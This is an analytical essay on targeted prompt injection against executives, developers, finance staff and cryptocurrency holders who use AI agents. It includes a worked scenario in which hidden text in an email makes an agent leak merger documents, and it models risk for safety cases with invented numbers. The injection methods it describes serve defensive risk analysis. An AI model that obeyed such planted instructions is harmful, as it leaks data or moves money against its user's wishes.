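# Targeted prompt injection against high-privilege and high-value users of AI agents

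## How prompt injection works and what makes a user worth targeting

In a prompt injection attack, a third party hijacks software built on a large language model by putting instructions in material the software will read, aiming to make the model act against its user's wishes. The term dates from 2022, before most people had encountered AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. Hijacking an agent can do more harm than hijacking a chatbot because the agent can take such actions as well as give bad answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, separates direct injection, where the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. In discussions of agents,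 "prompt injection" normally means the indirect kind.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), produces a likely next token, and repeats. The software around the model assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and, as the work proceeds, whatever the agent opens. If the agent opens an email, the software adds its text to the same sequence. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and train the model to give the marked text less authority. But the marks are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the marked text that way.

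*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the contents of the field separate from the command, so the database engine can never run them. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can trick it into using. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and abandoning the use case if the remaining risk is too high.

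Suppose the head of strategy at a manufacturer is quietly negotiating to buy a rival. She has connected an agent to her mailbox and the company's document store, and each morning she asks it to handle anything routine in her unread mail. An attacker who suspects the negotiations sends her an invitation to speak at a trade conference. The visible text looks like an ordinary invitation. Further down, in text the same colour as the background, the attacker has written a paragraph telling "the assistant" that speakers' background papers are due today and that it should send the latest document about the rival with the acceptance.

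The email does nothing when it arrives. When she makes her morning request, the agent fetches her unread messages, including the hidden paragraph, whose colour doesn't conceal it from a model that receives only characters. The model must then continue a text in which the user wants routine matters handled and the hidden paragraph describes one as outstanding. If the attack works, the model outputs a request to search the document store, then a request to send an email with an attachment. The surrounding software carries out both under her login because they have the same form as any other request. Her summary mentions only a conference invitation and a reply.

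This attack worked because the agent combined three capabilities that the Frontier Model Forum lists as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Without any one of them, the document would not have leaked, though an injection that only deletes files would not need external communication. A confirmation step might also have stopped the attack. Many agents ask before they send an email, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to read such requests carefully and to avoid instructions as broad as the one in the example. But a busy user who gets many of these requests may not read each one.

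### Frequency, success and cost

The head of strategy's risk depends on how many injection attempts her agent meets in a period, what share of them succeed, and how much harm a successful one does. If the agent meets *n* attempts, each with an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying that by the loss *L* from a compromise gives the expected loss, which is roughly *n* × *p* × *L* when successes are rare. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker who sees one attempt fail can change the next.

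Laboratory tests mostly measure *p* as the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculated this rate from a public competition by dividing successful attacks by total attempts. Entrants could see the conversation their text would go into and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to find these things out. The paper therefore calls its figures an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. The figures don't measure how often anyone will attack a particular user, and the paper warns against treating them as real-world attack frequencies.

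*p* depends on how well the attacker has prepared, not only on the model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that wording fitted to the agent's task multiplied successes by 5.6 on one test site and by 2.5 on another. A user's exposure therefore depends on how many attempts their agent encounters in a given period and how well prepared those attempts are.

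The harm an injection can do depends heavily on privilege, which is what an agent can read, change or spend with the access its user has given it. David C rates the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. The same hidden paragraph might only annoy one user for an afternoon but make another user lose an acquisition.

A user's exposure also depends on whether an attacker has singled them out. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) was written long before agents, but its distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks applies well to prompt injection. In an untargeted attack, the attacker goes after as many people or machines as possible, whoever they are. For prompt injection, this means placing text where any agent may encounter it, with almost no extra effort per victim. Many of the web page injections that *Indirect Prompt Injection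 in the Wild* (2026) describes are of this sort. Their writers aimed at a type of software, such as a crawler, a search assistant or a tool that screens job applicants, and did not need to know whose it was. In a targeted attack, the attacker prepares for a chosen person or organisation and spends effort on each victim. The NCSC says this preparation can take months.

### Spear-phishing, with a different party to deceive

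Spear-phishers have always chosen their victims and tailored messages to them. NCSC's *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns* (2023) describes how one group does this. The group studies a target through social media and professional networking sites, identifies real contacts, and opens an email account in one contact's name. It may correspond harmlessly with the target for some time before sending a link to a copy of a login page. It then uses the stolen credentials to read the target's mail and set up a rule that forwards new messages to the group.

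An attacker who uses targeted prompt injection chooses and researches a person, then tries to deceive that person's AI agent rather than the person. The attack can work even if the target never clicks on anything or opens the message. Because the agent is already logged in, the attacker does not need to steal a password, and two-factor authentication gives little protection. Training staff to distrust odd links also does not help much when they never see the link.

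Some of the differences favour the defender. The attacker has to learn about the person and also about which agent they use, which tools it has, and what it is likely to be doing when it reads the message. The agent may also be harder to fool than the person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, and predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist it better than a human. It adds that such a model will not always be feasible or cost-effective.

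Attackers can also try both routes at once. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one email contained a password-protected attachment for the human and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

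### Four groups of users

In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a restrictive setting that cuts off live web access and several other features. It gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of people who might need the setting, and said that most users would not. Executives are obvious targets, but developers, finance staff and cryptocurrency holders can be just as attractive to attackers, for different reasons.

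**Executives.** An executive's agent can typically read a mailbox, a calendar and confidential drafts. It can also send messages that people will act on because they carry the executive's name. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack, produced by OpenAI's own automated testing, in which a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Executives are easy to find because companies publish their names, and the NCSC notes that an attacker who knows who holds a role and that person's schedule can choose when to attack as well as whom. An executive can disown a false message with a phone call but cannot undo the leak of a merger plan to a competitor.

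**Developers with write access** can change code that others run. Their agents read bug reports, documentation and proposed changes, much of it written by strangers, and can edit files and execute commands. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an agent sets out to fix a bug and inserts a backdoor instead. An open-source project's public history shows who contributed what, so an outsider can often work out which accounts matter. Version control keeps the old code, so a developer can restore it in minutes, but that doesn't help people who have already installed the bad version or retrieve passwords it has already sent away.

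**Finance staff.** Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ* ("An invoice with switched bank details that only the AI sees"), an article by a Russian practitioner, describes a hypothetical accounting agent that sorts incoming mail, drafts payments and may also be able to change suppliers' records. Such an agent routinely handles invoices from strangers, so an attacker needs no elaborate pretext. Mascellino relates an example from Barracuda in which hidden text in an invoice email told the summarising assistant to add a false priority action about new payment details. Attackers can identify finance staff from job titles on networking sites, and many companies publish an address for invoices. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if the company reports it before the money moves on. An altered supplier record is worse than a single bad payment because it keeps diverting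 money until somebody corrects it.

**Cryptocurrency holders** are at risk when their agent can operate a wallet or a logged-in exchange account. The ledgers of Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies are public, so anyone can see that an address holds a fortune, though not who owns it. Some holders reveal this themselves by posting an address or boasting about a trade, and leaked customer lists can expose others. Nobody can cancel a confirmed Bitcoin transaction, so the victim's remaining hope is that an exchange later freezes the money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attack on a public web page is normally untargeted, though, and reaches large and small holders alike.

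Privilege and personal wealth don't always go together. Someone who maintains a popular piece of software in the evenings, for little or no pay, may have an agent that can alter code on a great many other people's machines. A wealthy retiree whose agent can only look up train times has given it almost no privilege, so an attacker who hijacks it cannot reach the retiree's money. Wealth raises the possible loss from a hijacked agent only to the extent that the agent can spend it or reveal something about it. The NCSC makes a related point about spear-phishing, that attackers choose some people for the information they hold and others because they are a route to somebody else. An attacker would target the software maintainer as a route to the software's users, who would bear most of the loss.

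### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and spread to other industries where failures kill people, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The standard definition it quotes asks for safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", so evidence that a system is safe in general is not enough. Engineers identify the hazards, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and then use design decisions and tests to argue that the system stays within it. AI developers have adopted the idea since 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and by November 2026 its *Managing frontier AI risk*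 listed them among the processes the company had introduced. Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the AI work for relying on tests at the time of release, whereas older industries keep the argument under review from the first design until the system is retired. This criticism applies especially to prompt injection, because attackers keep adapting after release.

OpenAI's two documents are mainly about models that might misbehave of their own accord, but a developer could make the same kind of safety case for an agent on public sale, with prompt injection as the hazard. The operating environment would then include the agent's users and the attackers trying to reach them. The developer might base the case mainly on the average risk across all users. Is that average misleading when some users are worth far more effort to an attacker than others? And how should the safety case treat the most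 exposed users, those with the highest combination of exposure and possible loss?

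## The case for judging an agent by its average risk

A developer could reasonably base its safety case on the average risk across all of an agent's users. Attackers have limited time and money, so they can put serious effort into only a few targets. Setting a safety standard as if every user had a determined enemy means assuming far more attackers than exist. The best-known version of this argument is in Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which he wrote at Microsoft Research and which long predates today's AI agents.

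### Why most users never meet a determined attacker

Herley compares two attackers with the same budget. Carl sends one attack to everybody and can reach twice as many people for much less than twice the cost. Klara puts effort into each victim, so doubling her reach doubles her costs. Herley calls Carl's attacks scalable and Klara's non-scalable, which correspond closely to untargeted and targeted attacks.

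His example is a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose Carl only broke even on it, and Klara spends an hour at the minimum wage on each person she attacks. The same $2,800 then pays for 386 attempts, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people. Let *N* be the number of people attacked, *Y* the share who succumb and *V* the average value taken from each victim, with *t* for the targeted attacker and *m* for the mass attacker. Klara does at least as well as Carl when

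*N*ₜ × *Y*ₜ × *V*ₜ ≥ *N*ₘ × *Y*ₘ × *V*ₘ.

Since *N*ₜ is tiny, Klara has to succeed more often or take more from each victim. Succeeding more often probably won't be enough. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement, but she may be behind by a factor of 100,000. He allows that a skilled Klara might make up the difference against the least successful mass campaigns, such as one kind of spam that succeeded about 8 times per 100 million messages. Her better option is to find people who are worth far more than average, but there aren't many. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. She therefore ignores nearly everyone, and most users never see an attack that somebody prepared for them.

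In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Herley used this to criticise how security engineers think. Their traditional model has one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works. Alice must block every possible attack, because missing one is as bad as missing them all. This may be right for some targets, but it can't have been right for all of the two billion people then online, since even two million attackers would have left 1,000 users for each. Under this model, everyone must also put unbounded effort into defence, with no way to decide which defences matter most.

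Herley's criticism applies especially well to prompt injection, which the NCSC's David C thinks may never be completely fixed. If a developer had to show that its agent would withstand unlimited attempts against any user, probably no useful agent would pass. A developer that judges its agent by average risk can ask whether a measure such as an extra confirmation step would prevent enough harm to justify the interruptions.

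### Weakest-link and sum-of-effort defence

Careless people escape harm surprisingly often, and Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain why. An attacker who wants one particular person will pick whichever method offers the best chance of success for its cost. That person has a *weakest-link* defence, because a single bad habit can undo all her other precautions. An attacker who goes after a crowd has to choose a method and use it on everybody. His expected profit is

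(1 − *s*) × Σ *pᵢGᵢ* − *C*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that user *i* succumbs, *Gᵢ* is what he gains from that user, *C* is the cost of attacking the whole crowd, and *s* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. Each user who takes more care lowers one of the *pᵢ*. If enough of them do, the attack stops paying and the attacker drops it, which also spares the people who took no care at all. This is a *sum-of-effort* defence.

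Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and software can discover the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into about one account per million customers. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they must share whatever is in that account. The attack as a whole may well lose money, even though each of these customers looks like an easy target.

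Similarly, a user who lets her agent read strangers' email and send attachments without asking has an obvious weak point, but an untargeted attacker profits from it only if enough other users have made the same choice and have something worth taking. The analogy with passwords is imperfect because passwords vary, while every user of a given agent may have the same model, so wording that hijacks one user's agent may hijack many. Florêncio and Herley think variety protects a population more than strength does, and a popular agent offers less variety. But this lack of variety also supports using an average, because one success rate describes users' chances fairly well if they all face the same untargeted attack on the same model.

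Florêncio and Herley limit their model to attackers who want money and don't know their victims. They exclude revenge, prolonged espionage and attacks on a single chosen person, and they accept that some high-value users may face an attacker who searches for their weakest link. The model therefore doesn't cover a competitor's spy who wants the head of strategy's merger papers.

### What an average does well

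An average is most useful for comparing one model with another. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results published with the model, Anthropic compared it with Claude Opus 4.8. Among the agentic safety tests, the largest gains were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in a test by the security company Gray Swan, and was zero in 129 browser scenarios. A true rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in a sample of that size.

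A company choosing between the two models can see that Opus 5 did better without knowing who will attack it. Boris Cherny of Anthropic also compared releases when he called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Averages can also show which safeguards work. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against browser agents and found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Even so, Anthropic described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

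These comparisons are less helpful when the tests differ. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Results also vary widely between uses of a single model. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Users of either setting would learn very little from a single number that combined the two.

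Multiplying the average loss by the number of users also gives the total harm. If an agent's 50 million users lose a mean of $2 a year to prompt injection, they lose $100 million in total, however unevenly the losses are distributed. A regulator deciding whether a defence is worth its cost would want that total, which includes the most exposed users' losses. But the $2 has to be the mean of actual losses. Multiplying users' average chance of compromise by the average amount they would lose if compromised underestimates the total if the users most likely to be compromised also have the most to lose.

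The third attraction of an average is that a developer can measure it before release, without predicting who will attack whom. Each of Anthropic's browser figures comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. That is enough to show that Opus 4.5's 8.0% is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13.8%, but too few to tell whether 1.4% is better than 1.9% once both models have the improved safeguards.

Developers can measure the attack success rate this way, but total harm depends on the mean loss, which is much harder to estimate. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley show that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 can add $10 billion to a national estimate. Losses from hijacked agents are also likely to be concentrated among a few users, so an ordinary sample could easily miss most of the harm. A developer who rests a safety case on the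 average therefore can't claim to know how much its users will lose as precisely as it knows a laboratory success rate.

### Visible, concentrated and extractable value

Herley's argument also gives a reason not to use the average for everybody. Targeting is profitable when value is concentrated in a few people and attackers can see who they are. If attackers can't tell which users are rich, they can do no better than choose at random, and every user is equally likely to be chosen. Whether the average suits users of AI agents therefore depends partly on what attackers can learn about them.

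A script can sort the addresses on a public ledger by balance for almost nothing. But Klara also needs a wallet owner's name and some reason to think the owner's agent can access the wallet. Some holders reveal both by discussing their trades and tools under their own names.

Job titles narrow the search to the few people in a company who can approve a payment or are likely to know about a merger. Herley (2012) himself suggests in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that senior officers of large corporations might be good targets for elaborate industrial espionage. But an attacker can't tell from a title how much of their authority a person has delegated to an agent.

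Lists of code maintainers probably meet the condition best, because download counts also show roughly how many machines will receive a change to each package. To show how little a single machine is worth, Herley's 2014 article reported that criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries. At that price, hijacking an agent with permission to publish a package that runs on a million machines would be worth $100,000 to $180,000, and Klara would have to research only one person to do it.

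Herley answers that visible wealth isn't necessarily extractable. He calls a target viable only if the attacker makes a profit, and notes that everybody knows who the world's richest people are, but attacking them is not a sure way to get rich. An attacker who steals a bank password but can't make an irreversible transfer has wasted his effort. Banks could reverse most transfers, so thieves relied on "money mules" to accept the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank couldn't reverse, and mules were harder to find than passwords.

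Viable targets are also hard to find. Suppose a fraction *d* of the population is viable and the attacker needs a fraction *T* of his attempts to pay off. Herley uses Bayes' theorem to show that, when *d* is small, the attacker needs signs that are about *T*/*d* times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must pay off, the signs have to be 500 times as common, and few are. In an example from Herley's 2012 paper, the attacker ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the whole top 1% of his ranking wouldn't pay, his most profitable strategy leaves about 95% of viable targets alone.

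This reply is strong where wealthy people give their agents little privilege, or where outsiders can't tell who uses an agent. It is weaker where attackers can already use public information to rule out most unsuitable targets. Suppose, for illustration, that one finance director in 100 has an agent that reads strangers' invoices and can change payment details. An attacker who starts with a list of finance directors needs further signs that are only about five times as common among directors with such an agent as among the rest. The agent may also turn access into money for the attacker, since it can make the payment itself, and a payment in Bitcoin needs no money mule.

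Herley's assumption about effort may not hold for much longer either. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper in which Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it profitable to attack niche software that previously wasn't worth the effort. Attacking individual people could become profitable in the same way. If software could research someone and write a tailored injection for five cents, Klara's $2,800 would pay for 56,000 attempts instead of 386. Many more users would then face tailored attacks, but the attacks would also be spread more evenly, and an average describes evenly spread risk better than concentrated risk.

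Herley wrote that if researchers can identify the niches that attackers profit from, people in those niches should invest extra in defence, and that if they can't, the extra spending is hard to justify. He added that defenders can observe whatever attackers can observe about a population. An agent's developer can often observe more, such as which users have connected a wallet or given the agent permission to publish code, so it would have trouble arguing that it can't identify the users who most attract attackers.

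## The case against averaging, with a worked example

Multiplying the average chance of compromise by the average loss can understate expected losses by a factor of a hundred when the users who most attract attackers also have the most to lose. Multiplying each user's chance of compromise by that user's loss, then adding the results, gives the right total, but that total is a poor guide to any individual user's risk. It may also become outdated as attackers respond to what the developer does next.

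### What multiplying two averages leaves out

Suppose a user faces *n* injection attempts in a year, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. Her chance of at least one compromise that year is *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a compromise would cost her *L*, her expected loss is *q* × *L*. Both *q* and *L* differ from user to user, so to find the mean loss across all users, E[*qL*], the developer has to calculate *q* × *L* for each user and then average the results.

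It may be tempting to average first. A security team estimates E[*q*], the average chance of compromise, another team estimates E[*L*], the average amount a user would lose, and somebody multiplies the two. What this leaves out is the covariance of *q* and *L*. For each user, take the amount by which *q* exceeds its average and the amount by which *L* exceeds its average, multiply them, and then take the mean over all users:

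Cov(*q*, *L*) = E[(*q* − E[*q*]) × (*L* − E[*L*])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[*qL*] − E[*q*] × E[*L*], so

E[*qL*] = E[*q*] × E[*L*] + Cov(*q*, *L*).

The covariance is zero if users with more to lose are as likely as others to be compromised. Lightning is roughly like this, since a house's value doesn't affect its chance of being struck. Attackers who choose their targets for profit, as Herley's Klara does, send more attempts to people with more to lose, which makes the covariance positive. It could also be negative, if valuable users protected themselves so well that they were compromised less often than everyone else.

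### A million invented users

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They don't estimate the risk of any real agent.

In this example, an agent has 1,000,000 users. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary users who each face one injection attempt a year and would each lose $200 if compromised. The other 1,000 are privileged users who each face 200 attempts a year and would each lose $500,000 if compromised. Every attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, whoever the target is, and each user is counted as compromised at most once.

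| | Ordinary users | Privileged users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per user | 1 | 200 |
| Chance of compromise | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Loss if compromised | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per user | $1 | about $316,500 |
| Expected number of victims | 4,995 | 633 |
| Expected total loss | $1.0 million | $316.5 million |

Multiplying the average chance of compromise, about 0.563%, by the average loss from a compromise, $699.80, gives about $3.94 per user. But the two groups together lose about $317.5 million, so the true average loss is about $317.50 per user, roughly 81 times as much.

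The covariance accounts for the whole difference. With two groups, it equals the share of users who are privileged, times the share who are not, times the gap in their chances of compromise, times the gap in their losses: 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.628 × $499,800, or about $313.60.

Put another way, the calculation used an average over all users ($699.80) when it needed an average over victims. Privileged users are 0.1% of all users but 11% of victims, so the average victim loses about $56,400. Multiplying that loss by 0.563% gives the correct $317.50. A developer with a complete record of incidents could therefore use averages safely here, but not one that estimates losses from its customer list before any incidents have happened.

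The correct mean of $317.50 is still far from any user's expected loss, which is $1 for an ordinary user and about $316,500 for a privileged one. If an insurer charged every user the mean, the premiums would cover the expected claims, but ordinary users would pay over 300 times their expected loss and privileged users about a thousandth of theirs. A safety case based on the mean would greatly overstate the risk for 999 users in every 1,000 and greatly understate it for the one privileged user.

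### Too many victims and too little loss

Averaging can also make a risk look worse than it is. Suppose the developer knows only that attackers made 1,199,000 attempts in the year, and assumes the attempts were spread as evenly as possible. Everyone then faces one attempt, and 199,000 people face a second. The developer would predict about 5,990 victims, compared with about 5,630 in the example.

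The even spread produces more victims because fewer of its successful attempts hit someone who is already compromised. Two hundred attempts with a 0.5% chance each will succeed once on average, so the 1,000 privileged users suffer about 1,000 successful attempts between them. But some suffer two or more while others suffer none, so only about 633 become victims. Each extra attempt on the same person adds less to their chance of compromise, so concentrating attempts on a few people always reduces the expected number of victims if *p* stays the same.

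A developer that counts compromised accounts would therefore overstate the problem by about 6% and might call its estimate conservative. If it then multiplied its 5,990 victims by the average loss of $699.80, it would predict a total loss of about $4.2 million instead of $317.5 million.

Counting each user only once is a simplification. It suits a cryptocurrency wallet, which a thief can empty only once, but it suits an executive's mailbox less well, because a second compromise six months later could expose different secrets.

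### How much depends on the 200 attempts

The least certain number in the example is the 200 attempts on each privileged user, which no laboratory test can measure. The next table changes only this number.

| Attempts per privileged user | Their chance of compromise | Product of the averages | True mean loss | True mean ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $3.50 | $3.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0% | $3.50 | $5.99 | 1.7 |
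| 20 | 9.5% | $3.56 | $48.69 | 14 |
| 200 | 63.3% | $3.94 | $317.52 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | $4.19 | $497.67 | 119 |

If attackers treat everyone alike, multiplying the averages gives the correct mean loss, even though a privileged user has 2,500 times as much to lose. The product underestimates the mean when attackers favour people with more to lose. Even a second attempt on each privileged user makes the true mean 1.7 times the product.

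A developer that watched only the product would see its estimate rise by 20% from the top of the table to the bottom, while actual losses rose 142-fold.

Herley's argument that most attempts at targeting don't pay is a reason to expect targeted injection to remain rare, which would put the example near the top of the table. But the example also gives attackers the same 0.5% chance of success against everyone. An attacker who has prepared for one person would probably do better, which would make the product even more misleading.

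### Why a survey of losses may not help

The developer could try to avoid these assumptions by asking a random sample of users what they had lost, but a sample of 1,000 from the example's million users would not give an estimate close to the true mean of $317.50. There is a 53% chance that the sample contains no privileged victim, which puts the estimated mean loss at about $1. There is a 34% chance that it contains exactly one, which puts the estimate at about $501. In the remaining 13% of cases, the estimate is about $1,001 or higher. The estimates would average out to the true mean only over many such surveys.

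Real losses are harder still to sample because they have no fixed maximum. Florêncio and Herley, in their paper on cybercrime surveys, model them with a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which a few very large values make up much of the total. They use the Pareto distribution, where the probability of a value *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵅ. For α above 2, the share *W* of the total that belongs to the top fraction *P* of people is

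*W* = *P*ᵏ, where *k* = (α − 2)/(α − 1).

American household wealth fits this distribution with α at about 2.32, so the richest 1% of households hold about a third of the wealth. The richest 1% of that group hold about a third of the group's wealth. Florêncio and Herley simulated 100 random samples of 1,000 households from this distribution and found that the sample mean varied considerably, even though every sample was random and every answer was accurate. As α gets closer to 2, wealth becomes more concentrated and the sample mean becomes less stable.

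Cybercrime losses appear to be more concentrated than wealth. A 2007 Gartner phishing survey found a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857. In a Pareto distribution with that median and mean, the top 1% of victims would account for 59% of the losses. Among complaints that the US Internet Crime Complaint Center referred to law enforcement, the median was $575 and the mean $5,580, which under the same assumption implies that the top 1% suffered 78% of the losses. These figures are nearly twenty years old, so the dollar amounts are out of date, but estimating a mean from such data is just as difficult today.

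The problem is worse when victims are rare, because most people in the sample have nothing to report. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate rests on 20 people. Even if their losses are only as concentrated as American wealth, about half of the estimate will come from one of them. This may be why the US Federal Trade Commission's estimates of identity theft losses went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. The 2006 figure would have been about three times as high if the commission had not excluded two people's answers.

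Florêncio and Herley recommend sampling the top of the distribution separately. The US Survey of Consumer Finances did this by choosing 3,824 households at random and adding 438 from two much richer groups, whose median net worths were $50 million and $300 million. The same approach works well in the invented example. If the developer surveyed 100 of the privileged users, it would find between 55 and 71 victims about nine times in ten, and would put their mean loss between $275,000 and $355,000. Getting honest answers might be difficult, though, because wealthy households refuse surveys more often than other households, and a company that has leaked its merger plans has reasons to keep quiet.

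Attack frequencies can be as lopsided as losses. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analysed 75.7 million attacks that the security company Symantec recorded between 2009 and 2012. Among exploited Windows vulnerabilities, the top 5% drew 91% of the attacks. A power law, the same kind of curve as the Pareto, was a plausible fit for Windows and for office software, with α at about 1.3 and 1.5. A power law with α below 2 has no finite mean, so the sample average never stabilises, however much data is collected. Allodi could not rule out a log-normal, which does have a finite mean. The data also come almost entirely from untargeted attacks on consumers' machines, so they show that attackers concentrate on a few vulnerabilities, but not that they concentrate on a few people.

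### When attackers respond to the defence

A developer can correct for the covariance by calculating each group's loss separately and adding the results, as in the first table. But this calculation still treats the 200 attempts as fixed. Attackers decide how many attempts to make, and they may change that number after the developer acts.

Suppose the developer improves its model so that each attempt on a privileged user succeeds 0.05% of the time instead of 0.5%. If attackers still make 200 attempts, a privileged user's expected loss falls from about $316,500 to $47,600. But if attackers lose very little by failing and respond with 2,000 attempts, the expected loss rises back to about $316,100. They might instead attack somebody else's agent, in which case this user's loss falls to zero and another user's rises. The change in *p* does not determine which of these will happen.

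Counter-terrorism analysts have argued about the same problem for years. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss, so the formula closely resembles *n* × *p* × *L*. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected, among other things, that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among the three quantities, which is the same covariance problem.

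Ignoring correlations can rank risks in the wrong order as well as understate them. A second invented agent has a million users, each with a 1% chance of compromise and a $1,000 loss if compromised. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $10 per user, which is correct because the users are all alike. The same method gives $3.94 for the first agent, which makes it look less than half as risky, but its users actually lose almost 32 times as much.

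Cox's other main objection is that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of thinking opponents can give ambiguous or mistaken results. He argues that analysts should instead model how opponents pursue their goals with the information they have. He prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

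*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths to 100,000 if that attack succeeds, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so on the face of it he will choose B and the defender should protect heavily against B.

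But suppose the attacker can do research before he chooses. If he can find out whether B would work, he will attempt B 60% of the time and A the other 40%. If he can find out about both, he might pick A whenever it would work and use B only when A wouldn't. Brown and Cox's figures then give the following expected deaths.

| What the attacker can find out first | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
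|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would each work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox suggest *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here that is light protection against both attacks, with at most 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. A and B could equally be two routes into an executive's agent, such as email and shared documents. An attacker who can buy the same agent and practise on it is well placed to find out which route works.

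Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking and picks the middle one, because he expects strong defences against the top two and thinks the bottom two are unlikely to work. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A developer could make its own forecast wrong in the same way by announcing which kinds of user it considered most at risk.

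In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee of outside experts largely agreed with Cox. It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence sensible headings for organising information, and it accepted multiplying them for floods and earthquakes, where the department's models were near the state of the art. It called the product inadequate for terrorism. The committee also distinguished correlations from feedbacks. Analysts can in principle allow for correlations by using conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an attack given the target's value, and still multiply the results. They cannot deal so simply with feedbacks, where a choice that changes one factor then changes the others.

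Feedback can occur without an attacker. The committee notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does get through. Similarly, people who hear that an agent has become safer may let it handle payments they used to make themselves.

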